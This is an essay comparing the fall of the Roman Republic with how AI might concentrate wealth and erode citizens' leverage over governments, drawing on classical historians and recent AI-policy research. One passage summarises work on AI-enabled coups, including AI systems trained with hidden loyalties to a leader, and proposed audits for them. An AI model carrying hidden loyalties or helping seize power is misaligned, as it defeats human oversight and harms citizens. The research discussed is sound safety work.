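The *International Business Times* reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of that year. The share was about 58 per cent in 1970, and AI can explain only part of the decline because most of it happened before chatbots existed. Gross income also includes what firms must spend to replace worn-out equipment. Computer chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a boom in data centres lowers labour's share of gross income even before owners make a profit.

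Where the profits go depends on who owns the companies. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it, OpenAI's non-profit foundation about 26 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic. Anyone can buy shares in Google's parent company or in Meta, but special classes of stock give their founders a majority of the votes. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, according to Federal Reserve figures.

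Computing capacity is concentrated as well. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), collected data on 500 large AI computing systems and found that companies' share of the total capacity doubled from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. About three-quarters of the capacity was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Their list covers a fraction of the world's systems, so these figures are approximate.

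AI money has also entered elections, on opposing sides. The political fund Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It opposes many state-level AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stricter safeguards. Rich Romans financed rival politicians too, but they risked a much larger share of their wealth. Crassus guaranteed debts for Caesar equal to about 12 per cent of Crassus's later fortune, whereas $100 million is 0.02 per cent of the roughly $500 billion that OpenAI alone was worth in late 2025. American politicians also do not get a province to plunder when they win. The cycle of debt and extortion therefore has no close modern counterpart, although a politician can still depend on one wealthy backer.

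### Whether existing capital becomes decisive

Some people who expect AI to replace most human work think it will make today's ranking of rich and poor permanent. At present, money often fails to buy results, because outstanding people are rare, hard to identify and not always willing to be hired. The rocket company Blue Origin started earlier than SpaceX and had more funding for most of its history, yet it fell far behind. If AI systems did the work, anyone with enough money could run thousands of copies of the best AI engineer. People without capital would then lose their main way of overtaking people who have it, which is being better at something.

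Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that if advanced AI continues to require huge investment and secret knowledge, governments competing with each other may give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies could then absorb much of the rest of the economy, such as energy and logistics, and punish a firm or even a country by cutting off its access. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and says it depends on how easily competitors can catch up with the leaders.

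That condition is the weak point in the argument. If good models are cheap to copy, owning one earns very little, and competition passes most of the benefit to customers. Some existing capital, such as an office tower or a consulting firm, could also lose most of its value in an economy that needs power stations and chips. In Garicano's model, the income goes to workers, not owners, as long as each job still needs a person. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whom Carvalho discusses, expected in 2023 that AI would lower many people's wages without causing mass joblessness, which would make it harmful but not decisive.

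Governments could also tax the owners. People often cite Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017) as a reason to doubt that governments will. It argues that the large past reductions in inequality came from mass war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from peaceful reform.

People could rise in Rome even though its wealth was extremely concentrated, which makes it a poor precedent for a society without social mobility. Marius, from a family with no senators, rose through war to hold the consulship seven times, and the former slaves Demetrius and Isidorus became rich. The rich needed capable people to command, manage and lend for them, and some of those people made fortunes of their own. AI would end this kind of mobility only if it could replace the managers as well as the field hands.

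### Taken or produced

The biggest difference is where the wealth comes from. When Sulla fined the cities of Asia, their citizens lost at least as much as Romans gained. An AI system that designs a drug or writes software can make the world richer. Suppose AI doubled a country's output from 100 to 200 while labour's share fell from 50 to 30 per cent. Workers' total income would rise by a fifth, from 50 to 60, but owners' income would rise from 50 to 140, more than twice what all workers together would earn.

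The contrast is not absolute, because conquest could also make Italy more productive, even though the initial money was taken from conquered people. Kay, in *Rome's Economic Revolution*, argues that plundered bullion and the credit built on it stimulated farming for the market, trade, construction and manufacturing in Italy. According to a review by Classics for All, he estimates real growth per head at 0.54 per cent a year between 150 and 50 BC. The figure is speculative, but growth at that rate would have raised average income by about 70 per cent over the century.

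Carvalho warns that AI might not cause a surge in growth, and that total output could even shrink if AI and robots replaced people. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, output grows with computing capacity, and the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue so far fits that model better. But higher output would settle only arguments about income. Romans could not create more consulships by conquering another province, and an AI boom would not create more presidencies or more controlling stakes in the leading companies. If rivalry for such positions is what makes very rich people dangerous to a state, growth may increase the danger by giving them more money to spend on competing.

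## From the land law of 133 BC to one-man rule: why the institutions failed

Rivalry among rich Romans was seldom deadly before 133 BC. Appian begins his *Civil Wars* by describing earlier quarrels over debts, land and elections as "contests within the law" that ended in concessions on both sides. After 133 BC politicians broke one rule after another, and each breach made the next easier to defend. The displacement thesis can explain the fall of the Republic only if displaced farmers helped cause some of those breaches.

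### The deaths of the Gracchi

Tiberius Gracchus took his land law to the plebeian assembly without the Senate's approval, which broke a custom but no law. Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, used his legal right to veto it. Tiberius then asked the assembly to remove Octavius from office, apparently for the first time in Roman history. According to Appian, 17 of the 35 tribes had voted for removal when Tiberius paused and begged Octavius to give way. Octavius refused, and the eighteenth tribe completed the majority. From then on, a tribune's veto could do little to stop a law if its supporters had enough votes to remove the tribune.

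Tiberius next stood for a second year in office, which also went against custom. A senator named Scipio Nasica demanded that the consul stop him. According to Plutarch, the consul replied that he would not begin the violence or put a citizen to death without trial. Nasica and his supporters went to the assembly themselves and clubbed Tiberius and his followers to death, in part with pieces of broken benches.

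Historians disagree about who wanted the land law. Henry Boren argued in 1958 that the pressure for it came from the city of Rome, where builders had prospered on the plunder of 146 BC until the money ran out. Anson, in *The Supporters of Agrarian Reform in 133 B.C.*, replies that the city's poor could not have passed the law. Inscriptions suggest that many of these poor were former slaves or the descendants of slaves. Since 169 BC former slaves had voted only in the four urban tribes, and a law needed the support of 18 tribes. Anson thinks its supporters were mainly tenants, farm labourers and owners of tiny plots who still lived in the country.

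If he is right, the crisis of 133 BC required rural people who wanted land, but they need not have been driven out by slave estates. The demand for land explains the law much better than it explains the killing of Tiberius. His term was due to end in December, and his enemies could instead have opposed his re-election or prosecuted him once he left office.

By 121 BC Gaius Gracchus was out of office, and his opponents were trying to cancel a colony he had founded at Carthage. After some of his supporters killed an attendant of the consul Opimius, the Senate passed a decree instructing Opimius to see that the state came to no harm. No law defined what such a decree allowed. Opimius took it as permission to attack citizens, which he did with Cretan archers. Plutarch puts the dead at 3,000. A court acquitted Opimius the following year, which gave later consuls a precedent for killing citizens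 without trial.

As consul in 100 BC, Marius acted on a similar decree against Saturninus, a tribune and former ally who had obtained land for Marius's veterans. Anson notes that Saturninus relied on country people while his opponents organised the city's residents. Rural demand for land therefore gave the Gracchi and Saturninus much of their following. But the emergency decree, which outlasted all their land laws, came from senators, most of whom had plenty of land.

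### The allies' revolt and Sulla's march

In 91 BC the tribune Livius Drusus proposed to give the Italian allies citizenship, and an unknown assassin killed him. Many of the allies then rebelled and set up a state with a capital, a senate and coins. Most historians think they were fighting for citizenship, though Mouritsen argues that they wanted to be free of Rome altogether. Neither account depends on slaves having replaced farmers. Land did contribute to the revolt, but the grievance came from a policy meant to help landless Romans, under which commissioners had been reclaiming public land that allies farmed.

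The terms on which Rome granted citizenship led to the next breach. Rome enrolled the new citizens in only a few tribes, so their votes counted for little. In 88 BC the tribune Sulpicius set out to spread them across all 35 tribes. He allied himself with Marius and carried a law that transferred the command against Mithridates, king of Pontus on the Black Sea, from the consul Sulla to Marius.

Sulla went to his army near Nola, in Campania, and told the soldiers what had happened. Appian says they expected a profitable war and feared Marius would take other troops instead. Six legions followed Sulla to Rome, but all except one of his senior officers refused to go.

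Appian says the soldiers wanted plunder and mentions no promise of farms. Robert Morstein-Marx suggests they also had a political motive. The people had elected Sulla consul, and Sulpicius had used gangs to force his law through, so the soldiers could believe they were defending the lawful government, though their officers evidently disagreed. Many of the men had probably enlisted to fight the allies, at a time when Rome was desperate enough to recruit former slaves. Some may have lost farms, but nothing suggests this decided how the army behaved.

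### What Marius changed in 107 BC

The usual explanation of how poor farmers led to Sulla's march starts with a decision Marius made nineteen years earlier. As consul in 107 BC, he needed reinforcements for a war against Jugurtha, king of Numidia in North Africa, and accepted volunteers who owned no property. In two articles from 1949 and 1951, the Italian historian Emilio Gabba argued that this completed the change from a citizen militia to a professional army. In this account, men with no farm to go home to needed a general who could get them land, so they gave him the loyalty they had once owed the state. Smithsonian magazine repeats a popular version of it.

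Peter Brunt, who also thought Italy's free population had shrunk, agreed that soldiers' need for land helped to destroy the Republic. He thought most of these soldiers came from the same rural class as the Gracchi's supporters. Those supporters had no weapons and could not save their leaders, but the soldiers had the arms and organisation of the legions. If slave estates had made the soldiers poor, then displacement contributed directly to the civil wars.

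Cadiou (2025) shows in *El ejército romano como agente político y social* that Brunt and Gabba disagreed about nearly everything else. Brunt thought it misleading to call the army professional, gave much less weight than Gabba did to personal ties between soldiers and generals, and wrote that "the significance of Marius' reform was very small". He also called Gabba "wholly mistaken" in supposing that veterans normally did not want to return to farming. Cadiou traces Gabba's theory to a 1948 university thesis on veterans, a subject Gabba's supervisor had suggested. Gabba restated his conclusions for half a century without answering the main objections. This history helps explain how the theory lasted so long on thin evidence, though it does not make the theory false.

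One of those objections concerns the shortage of recruits that supposedly forced Marius to enlist men without property. John Rich argued in 1983 that the shortage was largely imaginary. He also found no clear evidence that men without property dominated the legions by the early first century BC, or perhaps even by the allies' revolt. Gauthier (2015), in *Financing War in the Roman Republic*, likewise challenges the shortage and attributes the army's transformation to the civil wars, rather than treating it as their cause. Devereaux rejects the whole idea of a "Marian reform".

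In his 2018 book *L'armée imaginaire* ("the imaginary army"), Cadiou had already found that commanders in the first century BC still raised most troops by conscription. Volunteers appear mainly in the private armies that men without office raised during civil wars. Roman writers call soldiers poor, but Cicero could use the word even for men in the highest property class. Some soldiers took their own slaves on campaign. In 49 BC Caesar borrowed from his centurions and junior officers to pay the other soldiers a bonus, so those officers at least had savings.

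Cadiou has removed most of the reasons for thinking that landless men filled the legions, but he cannot say what share of the soldiers owned no land. Nobody knows how many citizens were landless either. A conscript whose family had five iugera and three sons might have wanted a farm as badly as a man with no land.

Brunt's view that the soldiers were countrymen has better support. Anson reports that Brunt collected 42 references to recruitment after 107 BC, of which only two specifically concern the city of Rome. Anson adds that politicians proposed to buy farms for Pompey's veterans with new revenue from Asia. If the men had wanted only money, giving them the cash would have been simpler. Soldiers therefore probably wanted land, but that does not show that slave estates had taken it from them.

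A promise of land was also probably not enough to secure an army's loyalty. Marius's veterans had received plots in Africa, yet they did not rescue him when Sulla took Rome. Lucullus's soldiers stopped obeying him despite the money he had given them. Pompey landed in Italy in 62 BC with a victorious army and disbanded it. His veterans then waited until 59 BC for land because senators blocked the necessary laws. If they had been ready to overthrow the state for a farm, the delay would have given them good reason to try. The Senate's refusal did, however, make them depend on Pompey and push him into an alliance with Caesar.

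### Slave revolts and special commands

Slaves fought three large wars against Rome in these years. The first began in Sicily around 135 BC, when slaves seized the town of Enna and made a Syrian named Eunus their king. Ancient estimates of his followers run from 70,000 to 200,000. The second, also in Sicily, began in 104 BC. The Senate had ordered the release of free people from allied states whom slave traders had illegally enslaved. The governor freed about 800 of them within days, then stopped hearing cases under pressure from their owners. The third began in 73 BC, when the gladiator Spartacus and some seventy others broke out of a training school at Capua. His army defeated both consuls the next year and, by Appian's count, grew to 120,000. Crassus destroyed it and crucified 6,000 prisoners along the road from Capua to Rome.

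Anson points out that free country people joined the slave revolts in both Sicily and Italy. Some were evidently poor enough to fight beside slaves instead of treating them as rivals for work. This does not show that slaves had taken their farms. Because Sicily was a province, its revolts are also no guide to what happened to citizens' land in Italy. No ancient author describes a plan by the rebels to change Rome's constitution.

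Spartacus's war affected Roman politics mainly through the generals who ended it. In 71 BC Crassus and Pompey had armies near Rome, and both were elected consuls for the next year. Pompey was in his mid-thirties and had held none of the lower offices that the law required.

The people then gave Pompey more power than any consul had. In 67 BC the assembly put him in charge of a war on pirates, with authority over the whole Mediterranean and up to fifty miles inland. The pirates were disrupting Rome's grain supply, so the city's residents had a strong reason to support the law. The next year another law gave him command of the war against Mithridates. In 59 BC the assembly gave Caesar a five-year command that included northern Italy, and a later law extended it. These votes were legal, but they weakened the yearly rotation that had kept consuls dependent on the Senate's goodwill.

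Displaced farmers could have influenced such votes. A man who moved to Rome could remain registered in his old rural tribe. Few members of those tribes travelled to Rome to vote, so his vote counted for far more than that of a former slave in an urban tribe. Nobody recorded who turned up, but Anson thinks wealthy members of the rural tribes who lived in or near Rome usually controlled the result.

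By the end of 50 BC Caesar's enemies wanted him to give up his army before he stood for a second consulship. A law of 52 BC had allowed him to stand without coming to Rome, so he could have gone straight from his command to the consulship, with no gap in which they could prosecute him. Appian says the Senate voted by 370 to 22 for both Caesar and Pompey to lay down their commands. The consul dismissed the meeting and asked Pompey to defend the state. In January the Senate passed its emergency decree again, and Caesar invaded Italy.

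Caesar had recruited many of his soldiers in northern Italy, including the region beyond the Po, whose people did not yet have full citizenship. These soldiers had not lost farms to the estates around Rome, and the quarrel behind the invasion of 49 BC was about Caesar's career. As far as the sources show, neither that invasion nor Sulla's march depended on displaced farmers.

### Farmers whom the state displaced

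Civil war certainly displaced farmers on a large scale, because the winners had to reward their soldiers.

| Settlement | Recipients | Source of the land |
|---|---|---|
| Sulla, after 82 BC | 120,000 soldiers in Appian; about 80,000 in Brunt's estimate | Confiscation, mostly from towns that had opposed him |
| Caesar's laws of 59 BC | Pompey's veterans and some 20,000 poor fathers | Public land in Campania, and purchase |
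| Antony, Octavian and Lepidus, from 41 BC | About 50,000 soldiers | Confiscation; they had promised their men the land of 18 towns |
| Augustus, 30 and 14 BC | Tens of thousands of soldiers | Purchase |

Historians have identified 46 certain and 30 probable colonies founded in Italy between Sulla and Augustus (Scheidel 2004, *Human Mobility in Roman Italy, I*). Plots varied in size, but if each of 80,000 Sullan veterans and 50,000 later ones received 20 iugera, the confiscations covered about 6,500 square kilometres. That is roughly the area of all the vines and olives in Launaro's deliberately generous estimate of the slave estates. Some of the land came from rich owners, so the number of small farms lost is unknown. Still, the state moved farmers on a scale comparable to the most that the wine and oil estates could have moved, and did so much faster.

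People who lost their land to soldiers did take up arms. In 63 BC Catiline's supporters raised an army in Etruria. Sallust says it drew on country people who had lost their land under Sulla and some of Sulla's own colonists who had since ruined themselves. In 41 BC evicted landowners came to Rome with their families to protest. Antony's brother Lucius, then consul, took up their cause, and Octavian besieged him in Perusia, now Perugia, until hunger forced him to surrender.

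These two revolts are the clearest cases of displaced Italian farmers fighting Roman governments, and both failed. Civil war had caused the displacement in both cases, so the evictions were mostly a result of the Republic's collapse, though they also left angry men for the next leader to recruit.

### Rival explanations

Brunt saw one continuous agrarian crisis from the Gracchi to Augustus. He could point to the land bills that politicians proposed throughout the period, and to the rural origins of both the Gracchi's voters and the later soldiers. But the later bills served mainly to reward veterans, and neither Sulla in 88 BC nor Caesar in 49 went to war over land. Brunt's view fits better after Caesar's assassination, when commanders openly competed for soldiers with promises of farms and cash.

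The German historian Christian Meier described a "crisis without alternative" in *Res publica amissa* (1966). Senators, equestrians and ordinary citizens all had complaints, but each powerful group wanted the old constitution to work in its favour rather than a different one. Romans therefore went on governing an empire with the institutions of a city, and dealt with each emergency through a special command or decree that weakened those institutions further. Sulla fits this description well, since he seized Rome by force and then tried to restore the Senate's control. The theory is hard to test, though, because Meier has to show that nobody with power could have supported a different system. The Romans did make one major reform, extending citizenship to Italy, although it took a war to force them.

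In *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic*, Erich Gruen argues that courts, elections and lawmaking still worked until shortly before 49 BC, and that civil war caused the Republic's collapse rather than resulting from it. The vote of 370 to 22 supports his case, because it shows that most senators wanted to avoid war. Gruen also objects that nobody has found evidence of a separate "military mentality" among the soldiers. However, the Republic was by then at least unusually fragile. It had already survived one consul's capture of Rome, both 53 and 52 BC began without consuls, and in 52 a crowd burned down the Senate house at the funeral of the politician Clodius.

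Harriet Flower argues in *Roman Republics* (2010) that Rome had at least six republics rather than one, and that the traditional system ended in 88 BC. Seven years later Sulla imposed a new constitution, which enlarged the Senate, added courts and restricted the tribunes' power to propose laws. Pompey and Crassus restored the tribunes' powers in 70 BC. The distinction between republics matters for the displacement thesis because poverty in 133 BC might help to explain why the older system ended without explaining why its replacement failed. The number of republics is partly a matter of definition, but Flower is right to warn against treating a century of events as one decline.

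Morstein-Marx, in *Julius Caesar and the Roman People* (2021), emphasises disputes about who had the final say. In 133 BC Romans disagreed over whether the people could dismiss a tribune they had elected. In 88 they disagreed over whether an assembly could take a consul's command away. In 49 Caesar claimed to be defending a right the people had given him by law, while his opponents claimed to be defending the state against a general who defied the Senate. These disputes explain why so many citizens could support a march on Rome without thinking themselves rebels. But politicians also chose whichever principle suited them, since Caesar used his legions to uphold a law passed by the people after Sulla had used his to overturn one.

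Edward Watts blames broken norms. In Smithsonian magazine he holds Tiberius responsible for bringing intimidation into politics, even though Tiberius's opponents did the killing, because once a politician uses threats, others know they can too. The same article connects this new style of politics with the secret ballot, which stopped leaders from checking how individuals voted. That can apply to elections, which had been secret since 139 BC, but Tiberius carried his land law without a secret ballot, because votes on laws remained open until 131, as Anson points out.

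Gruen and Morstein-Marx explain the marches of 88 and 49 BC with fewer assumptions than Brunt, since a disputed command is enough to explain each march. They explain the events of 133 BC less well, because Tiberius Gracchus could not have built his following on land reform unless many citizens wanted land.

### Why the unrest stopped under Augustus

Any explanation based on land shortage also has to account for why, as Scheidel points out, the unrest largely stopped under Augustus, when Italy was probably more crowded than in the time of the Gracchi.

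One possible answer is that many of the people who wanted land had left. In his article on mobility, Scheidel estimates that between 250,000 and 300,000 adult settlers and soldiers moved to the provinces from the 40s to the 20s BC. If nearly all of them were men, they amounted to roughly a fifth of Italy's adult male citizens on the low count. Their departure could have substantially eased the demand for land, but not for long. The census tally rose by 874,000 between 28 BC and AD 14. Some of those people lived in the provinces, but population growth in Italy had probably replaced the migrants within a generation or two.

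Military service abroad also became less important as an outlet. Italians made up 62 per cent of legionaries whose origins are known between 30 BC and AD 41, 37 per cent between 41 and 68, and 22 per cent between 69 and 117. Scheidel asks why so few Italians wanted a fairly well-paid job in the legions if Italy was badly overcrowded. Perhaps Italy was not badly overcrowded. That would weaken the high count and also his test, because there would have been less pressure under Augustus to cause unrest.

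Neville Morley thinks overpopulation contributed to the late Republic's conflicts, but he credits the emperors with unifying and pacifying Italy. Augustus held the powers of a tribune, kept troops in and around Rome, and chose most of the men who commanded the legions. Poor farmers might have been just as unhappy as their great-grandfathers, but they could no longer elect a tribune like Tiberius Gracchus, because no tribune could realistically have carried a land law against Augustus's wishes.

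Suppression is a reasonable answer, but it limits how much economics can explain. Poverty would cause a political crisis only where politicians had the means and the motive to organise the poor. Historians would still have to explain why the Senate could not restrain those politicians peacefully after 133 BC, as it had before.

Payments to veterans removed a different danger. Augustus, in *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*, his own account of his reign, says that he paid towns about 600 million sesterces for soldiers' land in Italy and 260 million for land in the provinces. The total was five times Crassus's fortune. He boasts that no earlier founder of military colonies had paid for the land. In AD 6 he set up a treasury that used taxes on inheritances and auctions to pay soldiers when they retired. A veteran no longer needed his general to win him land in a political fight, and civilians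 no longer lost their farms to veterans. This helps explain why the armies stayed quiet, but not why landless civilians, who received nothing from the treasury, did not rebel either.

When Augustus died in AD 14, legions on the Danube and the Rhine mutinied. Tacitus has them complain about low pay, endless service and retirement plots that turned out to be swamps or mountainsides. Some of the troops on the Rhine offered to make their commander, Germanicus, emperor, but he refused. In AD 69 other commanders accepted such offers, and their armies fought a civil war across the empire, though not over the ownership of Italian farmland.

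## What gives citizens a hold on the state: taxes, military service and work

Roman emperors could not rule without soldiers, so soldiers could sometimes choose the emperor. Several writers on AI think ordinary people influence governments largely because governments need them in a similar way. Governments run schools, maintain fair courts and put up with protest partly because they depend on people who pay taxes, do useful work and serve in the army or police. Citizen leverage is the power ordinary people get from this dependence and from any votes they have. If AI systems replaced most workers, officials and soldiers, a government could neglect its citizens and lose very little.

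### Four accounts of how citizens could lose their hold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes deliberate influence, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, from influence that nobody intends. People have the unintended kind because firms, armies and civil services can't run without them, and so can't treat them too badly for too long. Kulveit and his co-authors think this influence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

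In this scenario, people lose influence through competition, without a rebellion by AI systems or a human plot. Firms that keep human managers lose business to firms that don't, and governments that keep human analysts and soldiers fall behind their rivals. Tax revenue shifts from wages to AI profits, and companies spend some of those profits lobbying for more automation. Many of the steps would look like improvements, with less crime and better public services, and elections could continue throughout. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but can no longer influence their society's direction. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot meet their basic needs.

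Drago and Laine (2025), in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, worry more about the people who own or tax AI. They argue that powerful people and organisations look after everyone else both because ordinary people bring in taxes and profits and because they can threaten their rulers through votes or revolt. AI that replaced workers would remove the first reason. Their model is the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its citizens' work, and so gains little revenue from educating them. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse has begun when ordinary countries' revenues start to resemble those of oil states. They expect it to be stronger than the oil curse, because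 oil runs out and people have to extract it.

Carvalho makes a similar argument without a formal model. In his account, European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because unrest endangered them and stopped their factories. AI could reduce both dangers. He adds that the rich might leave the market economy altogether. A family that owns a car factory pays tax on its profits, payroll and purchases. If it converted the factory to make robots that cooked, cleaned and farmed the family's own land, the government would have no sales or wages to tax.

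Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster and more deliberate threat in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who seizes power today needs many helpers, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plan. AI could remove the need for those helpers in three ways. A head of government could deploy AI systems loyal to him personally. Somebody could train hidden loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Any of this could happen while most citizens still had jobs and paid taxes.

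The four accounts also differ on who ends up in control and what to do about it.

| Account | Who ends up in control | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly no human being | Ways to measure and protect human influence; they say nobody has a plausible complete plan |
| Drago and Laine | Governments and companies that live on AI income | Strong democratic institutions, and an economy that keeps people at its centre |
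| Carvalho | A small elite with its own machines | Limits on the economic power of AI companies; some legislators chosen by lot |
| Davidson and co-authors | One leader or a small group | AI that puts the law above its operator's orders; audits for hidden loyalties; wider access |

Roman history bears on two of the claims behind these accounts. One is that rulers treat people well largely because they need them. The other is that the need for willing helpers restrains leaders who want to seize power. The coup scenario depends on this second claim.

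### Would governments get the money?

The comparison with oil assumes that AI will make governments rich, but economic models published in 2026 give reasons to doubt that. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) looks at countries that tax wages more heavily than capital, as most of Europe does. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12 per cent but shifts income from wages to capital. If public services grow with demand, automating more of the public sector worsens the budget of the European Union as a whole and of all but two member states. The model leaves out job losses, which would worsen the budgets further.

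*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also points out that AI can be hard to tax. A government can tax a robot where it stands, but much of AI's value lies in software and other intellectual property. Unlike oil, that value can leave the country on paper, because a foreign AI company can charge its local branch a licence fee and record the profit in whichever country it likes. In the simulation, a levy on digital services recovers some of the money, wherever the servers are.

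For a while, many governments might become poorer and still depend on wage earners, who would keep some of their leverage. The few countries where the leading AI companies are based would be more like oil states. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But such a tax would also make governments depend on AI income sooner, which is what its supporters fear. The paper also overstates the evidence from oil states when it says most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

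*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios also share the assumption that technical progress will continue without interruption. Progress has not been interrupted so far.

### What Romans lost when they stopped paying tax

Rome is a useful case because its citizens stopped paying their main tax in 167 BC, 140 years before Augustus became emperor. The tax, *tributum*, was levied on property to pay the infantry. Estimates of the rate range from 0.2 to 0.46 per cent of a family's property a year. Rich landowners in each district paid the soldiers with their own money, then collected the tax from their neighbours. An unpaid soldier could legally seize the responsible landowner's goods.

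In *Political Cohesion and Fiscal Systems in the Roman Republic* (2022), the historian James Tan argues that the state's dependence on these landowners gave them power. By tradition the levy began in 406 BC, when a closed group of families, the patricians, held nearly all the high offices. Five years later, during a war, plebeian leaders blocked its collection. Plebeians won four of the six top commands for the next year, although no plebeian had held high office since 422. After another boycott, five of the six commanders in 396 were plebeians. From 366, plebeians had regular access to the consulship. All this comes from Livy, who wrote almost four hundred years later, and Tan accepts that nobody knows how good Livy's information was.

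The Senate no longer needed to tax citizens once great wealth was coming in from the provinces. In his dissertation, Tan (2011) concluded that untaxed citizens were "effectively disenfranchised" and could no longer stop aristocrats from enriching themselves at the state's expense. In a later article, he suggests more cautiously that leaders who did not need citizens' money could take a harder line with reformers, and that this may have contributed to the killing of the Gracchi and their followers.

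The historian Jérôme France doubts that people traded taxes for representation before modern times. Tan replies that people who can withhold something will want something in return for it in any period, even if they don't ask for a parliament. An episode from 42 BC supports him. The levy had returned the year before, and the three men then ruling Rome, Antony, Octavian and Lepidus, also wanted money from the 1,400 richest women. According to Appian, a woman named Hortensia asked in public why women should pay when they had no share in offices, commands or government. The rulers were furious, but the next day they cut the number of women to 400. Appian probably wrote the speech in his own words, but someone in antiquity evidently linked taxes to political rights.

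However, Hortensia and the other women were rich, as were the landowners who boycotted the levy in the fourth century. Tan's best evidence from after 167 BC also concerns the rich. Within about forty years, wealthy men outside the Senate were demanding seats on juries, and he thinks they wanted a public role to replace the one they had lost as tax collectors. A smallholder could pay late or undervalue his land, but no source describes smallholders winning anything that way. The last boycott Tan mentions was in 379 BC, so by 167 nobody had boycotted the levy for two centuries.

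Ordinary citizens also became more assertive after they stopped paying the tax. They gained the secret ballot from 139 BC, a land law in 133 and cheap grain in 123, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had been disenfranchised. Tan could rightly answer that voters could pass laws but could not protect the men who proposed them. But the Gracchi's enemies used clubs and archers, and it isn't clear that a tax boycott would have stopped them. The end of the tax probably weakened the local rich more than the poor, and the evidence that it helped bring down the Republic is suggestive at best. The change does fit one part of Kulveit's scenario, because nobody needed to plot against the taxpayers, who presumably welcomed it.

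Plebeians had also once put pressure on the state by withholding their work. Tradition says that they left the city together several times and refused to serve until they got concessions, the last time around 287 BC. In 121 BC, Opimius attacked Gaius Gracchus's supporters while they were occupying the Aventine, a hill associated with those walkouts. Most free Romans had not joined the occupation and went on working, so the episode does not show what a general refusal would have achieved or whether slavery had made free workers dispensable.

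### Why generals had to keep paying

Roman leaders never found a substitute for soldiers. They rarely armed slaves, and civil war forced them to bid against each other for citizens who could fight. Scheidel estimates that the armies received at least one billion denarii, or four billion sesterces, between 69 and 29 BC. That averages 100 million sesterces a year, nearly 30 per cent of Rome's annual revenue after Pompey's conquests, as stated in his inscriptions. Leaders raised much of the money by plundering and confiscating other people's property.

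The bidding for soldiers' loyalty was clearest in the months after Caesar's assassination. Antony met legions newly arrived at Brundisium, in southeastern Italy, and offered each man 100 denarii. Octavian, who was 19 and held no office, was already paying Caesar's veterans 500, more than two years' wages. Appian says the soldiers laughed at Antony's offer. Antony had some of them executed, and two of his legions soon went over to Octavian.

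Four years later, Octavian and Antony faced each other at Brundisium with armies full of Caesar's old soldiers. According to Appian, Octavian's veterans agreed among themselves to reconcile the two leaders, and to fight for Octavian only if Antony refused. Friends of both men negotiated a settlement that spared Italy another war for the time being.

Soldiers could therefore restrain their leaders as well as help them to power, but the restraint was unreliable. Almost all of Sulla's senior officers had refused to join his march on Rome, but it went ahead because the ordinary soldiers were willing. The soldiers' leverage over their generals also did little for people outside the army, such as the farmers who lost their land to veterans.

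### Votes, riots and grain

Citizens in the capital had other ways to press their demands. In 123 BC Gaius Gracchus passed a law that let them buy grain from the state every month at a fixed low price. In 58 BC the tribune Clodius made the grain free. Cicero, who hated Clodius, said that this cost the state nearly a fifth of its revenue. The usual ration was later about 33 kilograms a month, more than one adult needed but too little for a family.

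Competition for votes explains much but not all of this. Sulla ended the grain distributions after he had severely weakened the tribunes. In 75 BC, during a grain shortage, a crowd chased both consuls through the streets. The distributions resumed in 73 BC, three years before the tribunes recovered their powers. In 62 BC the younger Cato, a conservative senator, persuaded the Senate to spend 30 million sesterces a year on a larger scheme. Plutarch says the senators were afraid that Caesar would stir up the poor.

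As dictator, Caesar cut the number of people receiving public grain from 320,000 to 150,000, but neither he nor Augustus abolished the distributions. According to Suetonius, Augustus wrote that he had wanted to end them for good because people relied on them and neglected their farms. He gave up the idea because he was sure that somebody would bring them back to win popularity.

In AD 14 the choice of magistrates passed from the people to the Senate, but emperors kept feeding the capital for centuries. They had reason to, because they lived among the people who would otherwise go hungry. During a shortage under Claudius, a crowd trapped him in the Forum and pelted him with crusts until he escaped through a back door of the palace. He then offered to cover the losses of merchants who shipped grain in winter.

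Most Roman citizens lived outside the city of Rome and got no grain, so hunger and votes were not enough to secure it. The people who got it could frighten the government in person. AI may weaken this kind of pressure. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest and that later protests were smaller or rarer as a result. A Roman emperor with similar tools might have found the leaders of a crowd before it reached the Forum.

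### Italy after its citizens lost their leverage

The experience of Italians under the emperors is a further test. They contributed little to the treasury apart from some indirect taxes, and their votes no longer decided who governed. They also came to make up less of the army. Scheidel reports that between AD 117 and the end of the third century, only 2 per cent of legionaries whose origins are known came from Italy.

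Until the reign of Diocletian, near the end of the third century, the emperors exempted Italy from the land tax that provincials paid. Around AD 100 they also began to fund payments for poor children in Italian towns. If rulers treated people well only because they needed them, we would expect the emperors to have exploited Italy instead. Custom and sentiment may have protected Italians, but Italians also still had powerful allies, because many senators owned land in Italy. They also supplied most of the emperor's own guard, which had the power to kill him, until AD 193.

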